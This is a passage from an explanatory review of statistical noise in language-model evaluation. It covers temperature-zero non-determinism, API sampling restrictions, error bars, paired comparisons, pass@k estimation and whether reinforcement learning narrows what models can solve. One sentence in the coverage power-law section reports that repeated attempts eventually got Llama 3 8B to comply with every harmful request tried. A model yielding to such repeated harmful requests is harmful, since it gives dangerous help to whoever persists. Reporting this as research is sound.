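Yuan and colleagues chose their own hardware, but most people who test commercial models use an API, a software interface to the company's servers, and cannot see the hardware or the batch size. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) had already found that ChatGPT's programs still varied at temperature zero, though less than at the default of 1.

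Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured the effect more broadly. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and Mixtral-8x7B on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature zero, with a fixed random seed and identical prompts. The scores of the ten runs differed by 5 to 15 percentage points on some tasks. Here are the results for GPT-4o on five of the tasks, with a few solved examples in the prompt:

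| Task | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs | Right at least once | Right every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out the order of three objects | 36.8% | 99.6% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Choosing a humorous edit of a band or film name | 0% | 95.2% | 93.2% | 88.4% |
| European history | 9.1% | 81.2% | 89.1% | 72.1% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% | 89.0% | 57.8% |
| College maths | 0% | 50.0% | 88.0% | 44.0% |

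On the questions about band and film names, GPT-4o never gave the same text ten times in a row, but it almost always chose the same option. On college maths, it changed its choice on half of the questions. Across the models, Atil and colleagues found that longer outputs were associated with less stable answers, which matches the results for reasoning models.

The study reports a gap of up to 70 points between the best and worst possible performance. It calculates these by taking the best or worst outcome for each question across ten runs (the last two columns of the full results). Mixtral, for example, answered 75% of the college maths questions correctly in at least one run and only 3% in every run. Neither figure is the score of an actual run. The typical run scored 31.5%.

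Atil and colleagues didn't control the servers, so they could only guess at the cause. They suspected the techniques that providers use to process many requests efficiently. When they ran the smaller Llama model on their own GPUs without those techniques, its output was the same every time. This agrees with Thinking Machines' later finding about batch size. Another possible cause is that providers may move requests between different types of hardware.

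Later API models had the same problem. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 five times at temperature zero on programming tasks, using three methods of connecting the model to a program. The methods' average pass rates were between 73% and 77%, with standard deviations of 1 to 4 points. The standard deviations were as large as the differences between the methods, so a single run of each could easily have ranked them in the wrong order.

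### Making the output repeatable

Thinking Machines' remedy is to add the numbers for each request in the same order, however many other requests the server is handling. This is called batch-invariant computation, and it requires changes to matrix multiplication, normalisation (which keeps values on a similar scale) and attention (which combines information from earlier tokens).

Attention is the hardest of the three because it has to sum over all the text so far, and ordinary software splits that sum into more or fewer parts depending on how many cores are free. It might split 1,000 elements into four parts of 250 one time and two parts of 500 the next. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts. With a size of 256, it splits 1,000 elements into three parts of 256 and one of 232, so the additions always happen in the same order.

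With these changes, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical, but the software ran more slowly. On one GPU running an 8-billion-parameter model, the standard software completed 1,000 short responses in 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. Thinking Machines had put little effort into optimising the batch-invariant software, so further work may reduce the slowdown.

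The guarantee covers only one combination of hardware and software, because a different GPU or software version can still add the numbers in a different order. More precise arithmetic reduces variation from all these sources but does not guarantee identical output. In FP32, fewer than 6% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers on MATH500 differed between the 12 setups. Yuan and colleagues estimate that FP32 doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed.

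They advise testers to use FP32 for a single greedy run or, if there is enough computing power, to sample several times and report the average. Averaging reduces the effect of each rounding difference but doesn't remove it. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B sampled 16 answers per AIME problem in BF16, its average score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six setups. With 64 answers per problem, this fell to 0.4.

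### What developers allow in late 2026

All of this applies only when the tester can request greedy decoding, which is no longer possible on many leading models.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not support the temperature and top-p settings. The models also no longer return token probabilities, which a tester would need to spot near-ties or to score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters. OpenAI says developers who had set the reasoning effort to "none" or "minimal" should now use "low".

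Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* also tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and top-k (which limits sampling to the k most probable tokens) from all requests to Gemini 3.x models. Google deprecated the three settings on July 21, 2026, a step that usually comes before removal. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* states that the model ignores custom values for them, and Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* says the same of that model.

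A setting that the server ignores is worse for a tester than one it rejects, because a script that sets the temperature to zero will run without error and the tester may then report greedy decoding that never took place. As a substitute, Google recommends writing explicit rules into the model's instructions, while Google Cloud suggests adjusting the thinking level and fixing the format of the response. These steps may make the answers more alike, but they don't ensure that the software selects the most probable token. The lowest thinking level, "minimal", usually turns off reasoning, but Google warns that the model may still reason briefly on complex tasks.

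Anthropic dropped the sampling settings with Claude Opus 4.7, which ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, according to a guide from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many developers. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* doesn't mention their return. It says that reasoning is now always on and that a request to disable it returns an error, whereas Claude Opus 5 let users switch reasoning off at all but the highest effort levels. The same applies to Claude Fable 5.1.

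A tester can still give these models a bare prompt and accept only one answer. But without greedy decoding, that answer is a single sample drawn with settings the developer chose, so the run is no longer minimal.

Studies that keep the original design therefore have to use open-weight models or older ones, and the older ones are becoming harder to access. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already been using them. Since October 8, it has redirected requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ignores the temperature setting, so rerunning an old test script for Gemini 3.5 Flash now gives results from a different model.

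Testers who run open-weight models on their own hardware avoid these restrictions. They can choose the decoding rule, number format and batch size, and install batch-invariant software to make the output repeatable. However, for some open-weight reasoning models, such as Qwen3, developers advise against greedy decoding because it can cause looping. Repeatable arithmetic would not prevent this, and the model would loop at the same point in every run.

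## How much a score from one attempt per question can vary

Many leading models no longer allow greedy decoding, so running a test on them a second time would probably give a different score. Using a different set of equally suitable questions would also change the score, even under greedy decoding. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas that separate these two sources of error.

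### Question noise and generation noise

Let $p$ be the chance that one sampled attempt at a particular question is correct. The attempt scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its score has a variance of $p(1-p)$. Averaging $K$ independent attempts at the same question divides that variance by $K$. But $p$ also differs from question to question, and a tester who picks questions at random from a larger pool may happen to pick easy ones. The variance for one question is therefore the variance of $p$ across the pool plus the average of $p(1-p)/K$. Averaging over $n$ questions divides the total by $n$:

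$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p) + \frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)}{K}\right)$$

The first term is question noise and the second is generation noise. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, which is roughly how far the score typically falls from the model's average over the pool.

Take a test of 30 questions, and suppose that $p$ is 0.9 for half of the questions and 0.1 for the other half. The average of $p$ is 0.5 and every question is 0.4 away from it, so the variance of $p$ is 0.16. The value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.09 for every question. With one attempt each, the standard error is the square root of (0.16 + 0.09)/30, or 9.1 percentage points. If the tester always uses the same 30 questions, the 0.16 drops out:

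| Attempts per question | Standard error with newly drawn questions | Standard error on the same 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 points | 5.5 points |
| 16 | 7.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Unlimited | 7.3 points | 0 |

Sixteen attempts remove most of the generation noise and none of the question noise, which only more questions can reduce.

The column to use depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement from the US standards agency, calls the average over a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and the average over the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". It summarises *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which analyses results from 22 models and shows that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. *Measuring all the noises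 of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) argues that the fixed set is the right target only when those particular questions matter, as in a driving theory test with published questions. A claim that a model is good at competition mathematics is about more than the 30 problems tested, so it needs the larger error.

With one attempt per question, the two terms add up to $m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the average of $p$. A tester can therefore estimate the standard error from the score $s$ alone, as the square root of $s(1-s)/n$, but cannot tell how much of it comes from each source. If $p$ were 0.5 on all 30 questions, the standard error would again be 9.1 points, but all of it would be generation noise, and sixteen attempts per question would cut it to 2.3 points. The split differed in a real case from NIST, where a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables of penguins and on judging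 whether arguments were valid. On the penguin problems, their results on any one question were more consistent, but their accuracy varied more from question to question.

Repeating a test on the same tasks shows only the generation noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repair tasks, with two scaffolds. With the simpler scaffold, one of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks on average. Its scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. For a single run on a fresh set of 500 similar tasks, the formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points, which is larger because it also includes variation from the choice of tasks.

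### Why a score that never changes is not a precise one

Suppose that $p$ is 0.6 on every question and that greedy decoding always produces the model's most common answer. The greedy score is then 100% in every run, while sampled accuracy averages 60%. A tester who repeated the greedy run would see no variation, even though the score is 40 points above the average accuracy a user would get with sampling.

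Greedy scores also contain question noise. Wang imagines two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the two-point lead is weak evidence that the second model would do better on other questions.

Miller advises testers not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions whose values of $p$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance per question is 1/4, of which question noise contributes 1/12 and generation noise 1/6. With sampling, enough repeats can bring the total close to 1/12. At temperature zero, the model either always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong. The total is still 1/4, but it is all question noise, so repeats cannot reduce it. In a second example, where $p$ runs from 1/3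 to 1, temperature zero also raises the expected score from 67% to 75%.

Wang found the same trade-off in real results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Question noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and generation noise was larger at 0.8, but the total was similar at both. For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, Miller recommends using the probability the model gives the correct letter as its score, which removes generation noise without changing the temperature.

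In the software repair tests, runs still differed at temperature zero, for the reasons covered in the previous section and perhaps also because the tools behaved differently from run to run. The spread between runs was at least as large at temperature zero as at the recommended temperature for all six combinations of model and scaffold. Lowering the temperature to zero also reduced DeepSWE-preview's average with the simpler scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%.

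### Small mathematics benchmarks

Generation noise is especially large on short tests of reasoning models. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 20 random seeds, the numbers that fix the random draws. The tests included the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and 40 from AMC 2023, another school competition.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds, but the upper figure is too high to be a standard deviation. With one independent attempt at each of 30 questions, the standard deviation from generation noise is at most 9.1 points, when the chance $p$ of a correct answer is 0.5 for every question. Fifteen points is more likely the gap between the best and worst runs. In the paper's later tests with ten seeds per model, the standard deviations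 on AIME 2024 were mostly between 3 and 8 points, which is still large compared with the improvements that papers report.

Those later tests included several models that other groups had made by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B further with reinforcement learning. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation between runs:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (the starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
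| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

Open-RS2 averaged 2.6 points more than the starting model on AIME 2024, a difference that was not statistically significant. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a single run of each model would still put Open-RS2 ten or more points ahead about one time in five.

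The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks. Differences in settings are a more likely explanation for these gains than luck in sampling, because Hochlehnert and colleagues list the developers as having sampled 32 answers per problem. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved a model's average by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved it by up to 8. Switching computing clusters also changed one model's score by up to 8 points. More seeds do not remove such differences, so Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the best temperature and top-p for each model as well as running small tests with at least ten seeds. For the starting model, averaging ten runs would reduce the generation noise on AIME 2024 from 4.8 points to about 1.5.

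Comparing results on the 2025 exam with those on the older one helps show how much scores depend on the choice of questions. DeepScaleR led the starting model by about 8 points on both exams, but FastCuRL's lead shrank from 7.6 points on the older exam to 4.7 on the 2025 exam, and II-Thought's from 3.3 to 1.7. Hochlehnert and colleagues take the smaller leads as a sign that the training had fitted the older benchmark too closely. They may be right, but each exam has just 30 problems, so the choice of problems could explain some of the change.

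### Error bars for related questions and short tests

The variance formula assumes that the tester picks each question independently. Many benchmarks have several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for the correlation between results in the same group. For an Anthropic model on DROP, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, three times the ordinary figure of 0.44. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it was almost twice the ordinary figure.

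Repeated attempts at the same question are also not independent. In the example with 30 questions and 16 attempts each, treating all 480 answers as independent would give a standard error of 2.3 points, but the correct figure for newly drawn questions is 7.4.

Testers usually report a 95% confidence interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. This relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show that this method makes short tests look too precise in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. If a model gets all 30 questions right, for example, $s(1-s)$ is zero and so is the width of the interval. In simulated tests with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

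Their Bayesian alternative begins by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. After $S$ correct answers to $N$ questions, the probabilities follow a beta distribution:

$$\text{Beta}(1 + S,\; 1 + N - S)$$

For 30 correct answers out of 30, the middle 95% of this distribution runs from 88.8% to 99.9%. The Wilson interval, an older, non-Bayesian formula, gives 88.6% to 100%, and the two methods did about equally well in the simulations. The Bayesian approach had a clearer advantage when questions were related or when two models answered the same questions. In those cases, the other methods that Bowyer and colleagues tried often gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests.

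The main simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian method because they drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that it assumed. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian method generally still did at least as well as the usual interval. Keller and colleagues instead use a mixed model that estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability together. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data.

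### Comparing two models

The standard error of the gap between two separate scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. In the competitive programming study by Hadhoud and colleagues, GPT-5 solved 67.5% of 83 problems and o3 solved 51.8%. Their standard errors are 5.1 and 5.5 points, so the 15.7-point gap has a standard error of 7.5 points. Even a lead that large barely exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

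This calculation ignores the fact that both models attempted the same problems. A paired comparison looks at the difference on each question, so an unusually hard set of questions, which would lower both scores, matters less. Suppose that model A gets 50 of 100 questions right and model B gets 60. If $a$ is the share of questions that only A got right and $b$ the share that only B got right, then

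$$\text{standard error of the gap} = \sqrt{\frac{a + b - (b - a)^2}{n}}$$

If the models' successes were unrelated, only A would be right on about 20 questions and only B on about 30. The standard error would be 7.0 points, the same as in an unpaired comparison. If only A was right on 5 and only B on 15, the standard error would be 4.4 points, and the ten-point gap would be significant. Both cases give the same scores, so others can make this comparison only if testers publish results for each question.

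Pairing reduces question noise but not generation noise, because the two models' random draws are independent. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that generation noise was usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons. Combining pairing with repeated attempts can therefore help a great deal. For typical models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang estimates that a gap must be at least this large to be significant:

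| | One attempt per question | Average of many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

Testers can use the same reasoning to plan a test. Miller calculates that a paired comparison with no generation noise needs about 969 questions to detect a true gap of three points 80% of the time. Adding the generation noise from his other examples to the same formula raises the number to about 3,900 questions with one sampled attempt each. Miller also finds that, on a test of 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

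With enough attempts per question, even a tiny gap between two models becomes statistically significant. Wang describes two models with success rates of 60% and 61% on each of 100 true-or-false questions. Enough sampling would show that the second is better, but both would score 100% if each question were decided by a majority vote over many attempts. Whether the one-point gap matters depends on how people will use the models.

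### More questions or more attempts

Suppose that a tester can afford a total of $T$ attempts and has plenty of questions. With $K$ attempts on each of $T/K$ questions, the variance becomes

$$\frac{K \times \operatorname{Var}(p) + \text{average of } p(1-p)}{T}$$

This is smallest when $K$ is 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different measurement, under the assumption that new prompts cost nothing. With the values of $p$ from the first example, 480 attempts could give any of these standard errors:

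| Questions | Attempts per question | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | 1 | 2.3 points |
| 120 | 4 | 3.9 points |
| 30 | 16 | 7.4 points |

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared repeating questions with asking new ones on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for new questions first and, when those ran out, for rewording the prompt. Asking each question once worked well until no new questions were left, after which a larger budget could not reduce the error.

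Messing's result is compatible with Wang's finding that generation noise is usually larger than question noise. Messing was estimating accuracy, while Wang was comparing pairs of models, which removes much of the question noise. If new questions are free, one attempt per question is still the best use of a fixed number of attempts in a paired comparison, but the advantage can be small. In one of Wang's examples, which compares two training runs from the same starting point, the standard error from questions was about a sixth of that from generation. Making five attempts at each of a fifth as many questions would increase the total standard error by only about 5%. If an expert has to write and check each new question, repeated attempts are probably the better choice.

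Repeats are also the only option when the tester has used every question or cares only about a fixed set. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) recommends giving each question attempts in proportion to the standard deviation of its results, so a question with a $p$ of 0.5 would get about five times as many as one with a $p$ of 0.99. The tester does not know these values in advance, so the method starts with a few attempts at every question. One risk is that a question the model happens to get right every time in the first round will appear to have no variation and get no further attempts.

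A compromise is to run the whole evaluation once and repeat a small part of it. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) sampled each of 16 models once at about 624 points in conversations, and ran two of the models three times to check that their ranking was stable.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, work out how much such partial repeats can reveal about a fixed set. Suppose a tester plans five runs of each of 880 programming tasks. If all five runs of each task would agree, one run per task gives the exact average over all 4,400 runs. But the tester can't know that they would agree without repeating some tasks, so a valid interval for that average has to stay wide. Cheng and colleagues use 1,100 runs, with one run of every task and a second run of 220 tasks chosen at random. If few of the repeated pairs disagree, the interval can be narrower.

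On recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, using one run for each of 880 tasks plus 220 repeats gave narrower intervals than choosing 1,100 of the 4,400 runs at random. This held for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The intervals cover only those 880 tasks. For a claim about programming tasks in general, the tester would also have to include the uncertainty from which tasks were sampled, and 220 new tasks would usually have been more useful than the 220 repeats.

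## Succeeding at least once in many attempts

Asking a model the same question several times reduces the noise in its average score and can show whether it ever solves a question it usually gets wrong. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. A model that scores higher than another on a single attempt can score lower on pass@k. The measure is also central to a dispute over whether a common kind of training lets models solve new problems or only makes them more consistent on problems they could already solve.

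### Computing pass@k

If $p$ is again the chance that one sampled attempt at a question is correct, all $k$ independent attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A benchmark's pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a question succeeds, averaged over all its questions. The attempts have to be sampled, because repeated greedy attempts would mostly give the same answer.

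The tester does not know $p$. One option is to make exactly $k$ attempts at each question and check whether any of them is correct, but the result is then either 0 or 1 for each question, which makes the average noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made 200 attempts at each question and calculated how often a smaller set of them would have contained a correct one. Suppose that $c$ of $n$ attempts are correct. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ attempts, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of those choices contain only wrong answers. The estimate is the share of choices that contain at least one correct answer:

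$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If 2 of 10 attempts are correct and $k = 5$, there are 252 possible sets of 5 attempts, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.778. If fewer than $k$ attempts are wrong, every set of $k$ attempts includes a correct one and the estimate is 1.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many repetitions of the test. Any particular set of $k$ attempts has a probability of $1-(1-p)^k$ of containing at least one success. The estimate averages over all such sets, so it has the same expected value. The overlap between sets affects only how much the estimate varies.

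A tempting shortcut is to estimate $p$ as $c/n$ and put it into the first formula. In the example, this gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.672. That would be the right answer if $p$ were exactly 0.2, but the shortcut is still too low on average, because the number of correct attempts varies from test to test. The table shows both methods when $p$ really is 0.2 and the true pass@5 is therefore 67.2%:

| Correct attempts out of 10 | Chance of this result | Shortcut | Unbiased estimate |
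|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 26.8% | 41.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 30.2% | 67.2% | 77.8% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 83.2% | 91.7% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 92.2% | 97.6% |
| Average over all results | | 59.4% | 67.2% |

Both methods give 0 when no attempt succeeds, and only the unbiased estimate is high enough in the other rows to bring the average up to the true value. The shortcut's error shrinks as $n$ grows, but Chen and colleagues found that some of it remained even when $n$ was more than five times $k$. A tester who used the shortcut could therefore raise a model's score just by drawing more samples.

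### How a ranking reverses

Suppose model X has a 50% chance of solving each question on a test, while model Y always solves the same 60% of the questions and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per question | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 60% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 60% |

Model Y is ahead with one attempt and behind with two or more. A tester could not tell this from the single-attempt scores. Putting Y's average of 60% into the formula for pass@8 would give 99.9%, which is far too high, because the formula works only for one question at a time. To calculate pass@k for a benchmark, the tester needs to know how the successes are distributed across questions.

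X is the better choice for someone who can check eight answers and keep a correct one, but Y is better for someone who has to use the first answer. Y also has the higher pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts are correct, at 60% compared with 0.4% for X.

### From Codex to 10,000 attempts

Chen and colleagues introduced their estimator along with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and the HumanEval problems. The largest version of Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. On three example problems in their paper, a single attempt succeeded with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 attempts, Codex would be almost certain to solve the first two and have a 39% chance of solving the third.

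For a smaller version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100. A higher temperature makes each attempt less reliable but the attempts more varied, which helps when only one has to work. A tester who measures pass@1 and pass@100 at the same temperature may therefore understate one of them.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, extended the experiment to as many as 10,000 attempts per problem. The title refers to the idea that monkeys typing at random for long enough would eventually produce any given text. The study calls the share of problems solved by at least one attempt "coverage", which is the same as pass@k. Some of its results are:

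| Benchmark | Model | Fewer attempts | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite (real software repairs) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% with 1 | 56% with 250 |
| CodeContests (competitive programming) | Gemma-2B | 0.02% with 1 | 7.1% with 10,000 |
| MATH (competition maths) | Pythia-160M | 0.27% with 1 | 57% with 10,000 |
| MATH | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 82.9% with 100 | 98.4% with 10,000 |

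The best single-attempt result on SWE-bench Lite at the time was 43%, from a system that combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved more problems than that with 250 attempts at each, although it solved far fewer with one. Repeated attempts could also save money. With the same scaffold, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems with five attempts at each, for about $11 in total. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 24% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

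The result for Pythia-160M is harder to interpret. The model is tiny by 2024 standards, and it seems unlikely that it solved more than half of a set of competition problems by reasoning. Many answers in MATH are short numbers, which a model can sometimes guess correctly. On CodeContests, where a correct answer is a whole working program, no Pythia model solved any problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suggest that this is because Pythia was trained on less code, but the difficulty of guessing a program may also have contributed.

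### Why coverage grows smoothly

Brown and colleagues found that coverage often rose smoothly with the number of attempts. For many models and tasks, the logarithm of coverage roughly followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplied that logarithm by about the same factor.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that this is surprising, because the chance that all $k$ attempts at any one problem fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially. If $p$ is 0.5, that chance is about 0.1% after ten attempts and negligible after a hundred. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that individual problems in Brown and colleagues' data behaved this way.

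Their explanation is that a benchmark contains questions of very different difficulty. Suppose that the values of $p$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that all $k$ attempts fail is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k \, dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

The share of questions still unsolved is about 9% after ten attempts, 1% after a hundred and 0.1% after a thousand. The model quickly solves the questions with a high $p$, leaving a shrinking group of very hard ones. With each tenfold increase in attempts, it solves roughly the same proportion of the remaining questions.

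More generally, if the density of questions near $p = 0$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, the share of questions still unsolved after $k$ attempts eventually falls in proportion to $k^{-b}$. An even spread corresponds to $b = 1$. If $b$ is 0.3, very hard questions are much more common, and making ten times as many attempts only halves the number still unsolved.

Schaeffer and colleagues also showed the reverse, that under mild assumptions a power law implies a tail of very hard questions. One exception to the power law fits this account. When other researchers repeatedly tried to get Llama 3 8B to comply with harmful requests, their success rate rose faster than any power law. Every request eventually succeeded, so no tail of very hard cases slowed the rise.

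Testers can therefore forecast the benefit of more attempts by estimating the distribution of $p$ from a moderate number of attempts per question and calculating the rest of the curve. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, this method estimated the exponent $b$ with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line directly to the coverage results. A single attempt per question is not enough, because it cannot show how $p$ is distributed.

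### What newer models gain

Recent models still gain from repeated attempts, but how much they gain depends heavily on the test. Yari and Koto (2026), in *AMIR-GRPO*, report results for several small models they trained further on school maths. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after a standard form of this training. The last column gives the pass@4 the model would have if every question were equally hard for it.

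| Benchmark | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@4 if all questions were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 90.4% | 96.4% | 100% |
| AMC 2023 (school competition) | 45.0% | 63.7% | 90.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 36.2% | 50.5% | 83.4% |
| AIME 2025 (harder school competition) | 4.2% | 12.1% | 15.8% |

Three more attempts nearly tripled the score on AIME 2025 but added only six points on GSM8K, where there was little room to improve. The gains on AMC and OlympiadBench were less than half of what they would have been if all the questions on each test were equally difficult for the model. On those tests, the model is partly like Y, in that it nearly always solves some questions and almost never solves others.

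A leading model in late 2026 would gain almost nothing from repeated attempts on GSM8K, but it could still gain a lot on problems near the limit of its ability, where $p$ is small but not zero.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

Many reasoning models get part of their ability from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model samples several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. A widely used version called GRPO compares each solution's score with the average score of a group of solutions to the same problem. Developers hoped that models trained this way would discover new ways of reasoning, much as game-playing programs discovered new strategies.

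Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested that hope by comparing trained models with the base models they started from. The trained models were better with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. The pattern appeared in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Here are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, as GRPO training went on:

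| | Training problems: pass@1 | Pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, accuracy with one attempt on new problems almost tripled, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell by about five points. The base model resembles X, and the trained one has moved towards Y. On AIME 2024, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained by another project solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but does not add new ones. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger model raised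 the whole pass@k curve.

The paper's results are less uniform than this summary suggests. After training with three of the six algorithms compared, pass@256 on new Omni-MATH problems was 69.2% or 69.7%, slightly above the base model's 69.1%. On MATH500, all six trained versions matched or beat the base model at 256 attempts. These differences are mostly too small to show that training helped, but they do not fit the claim that base models consistently do better at large $k$. A lower pass@256 also does not prove that an ability has disappeared, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would solve it within 256 attempts only 23% of the time.

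One reply is that large values of $k$ reward lucky guesses. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) reports results on a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers among them. The base model solved every problem at least once in about 8,000 attempts. Picking one of the 30 answers at random would give a 97% chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts. Even on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues used.

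Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They point to programming, where guessing a program that passes all the tests is close to impossible and the base models still caught up. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they removed problems that the model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. Of the six remaining hard problems they could judge, the base model had sound reasoning for five. This is good evidence against pure guessing on GSM8K but weak evidence on AIME, where it rests on only six problems.

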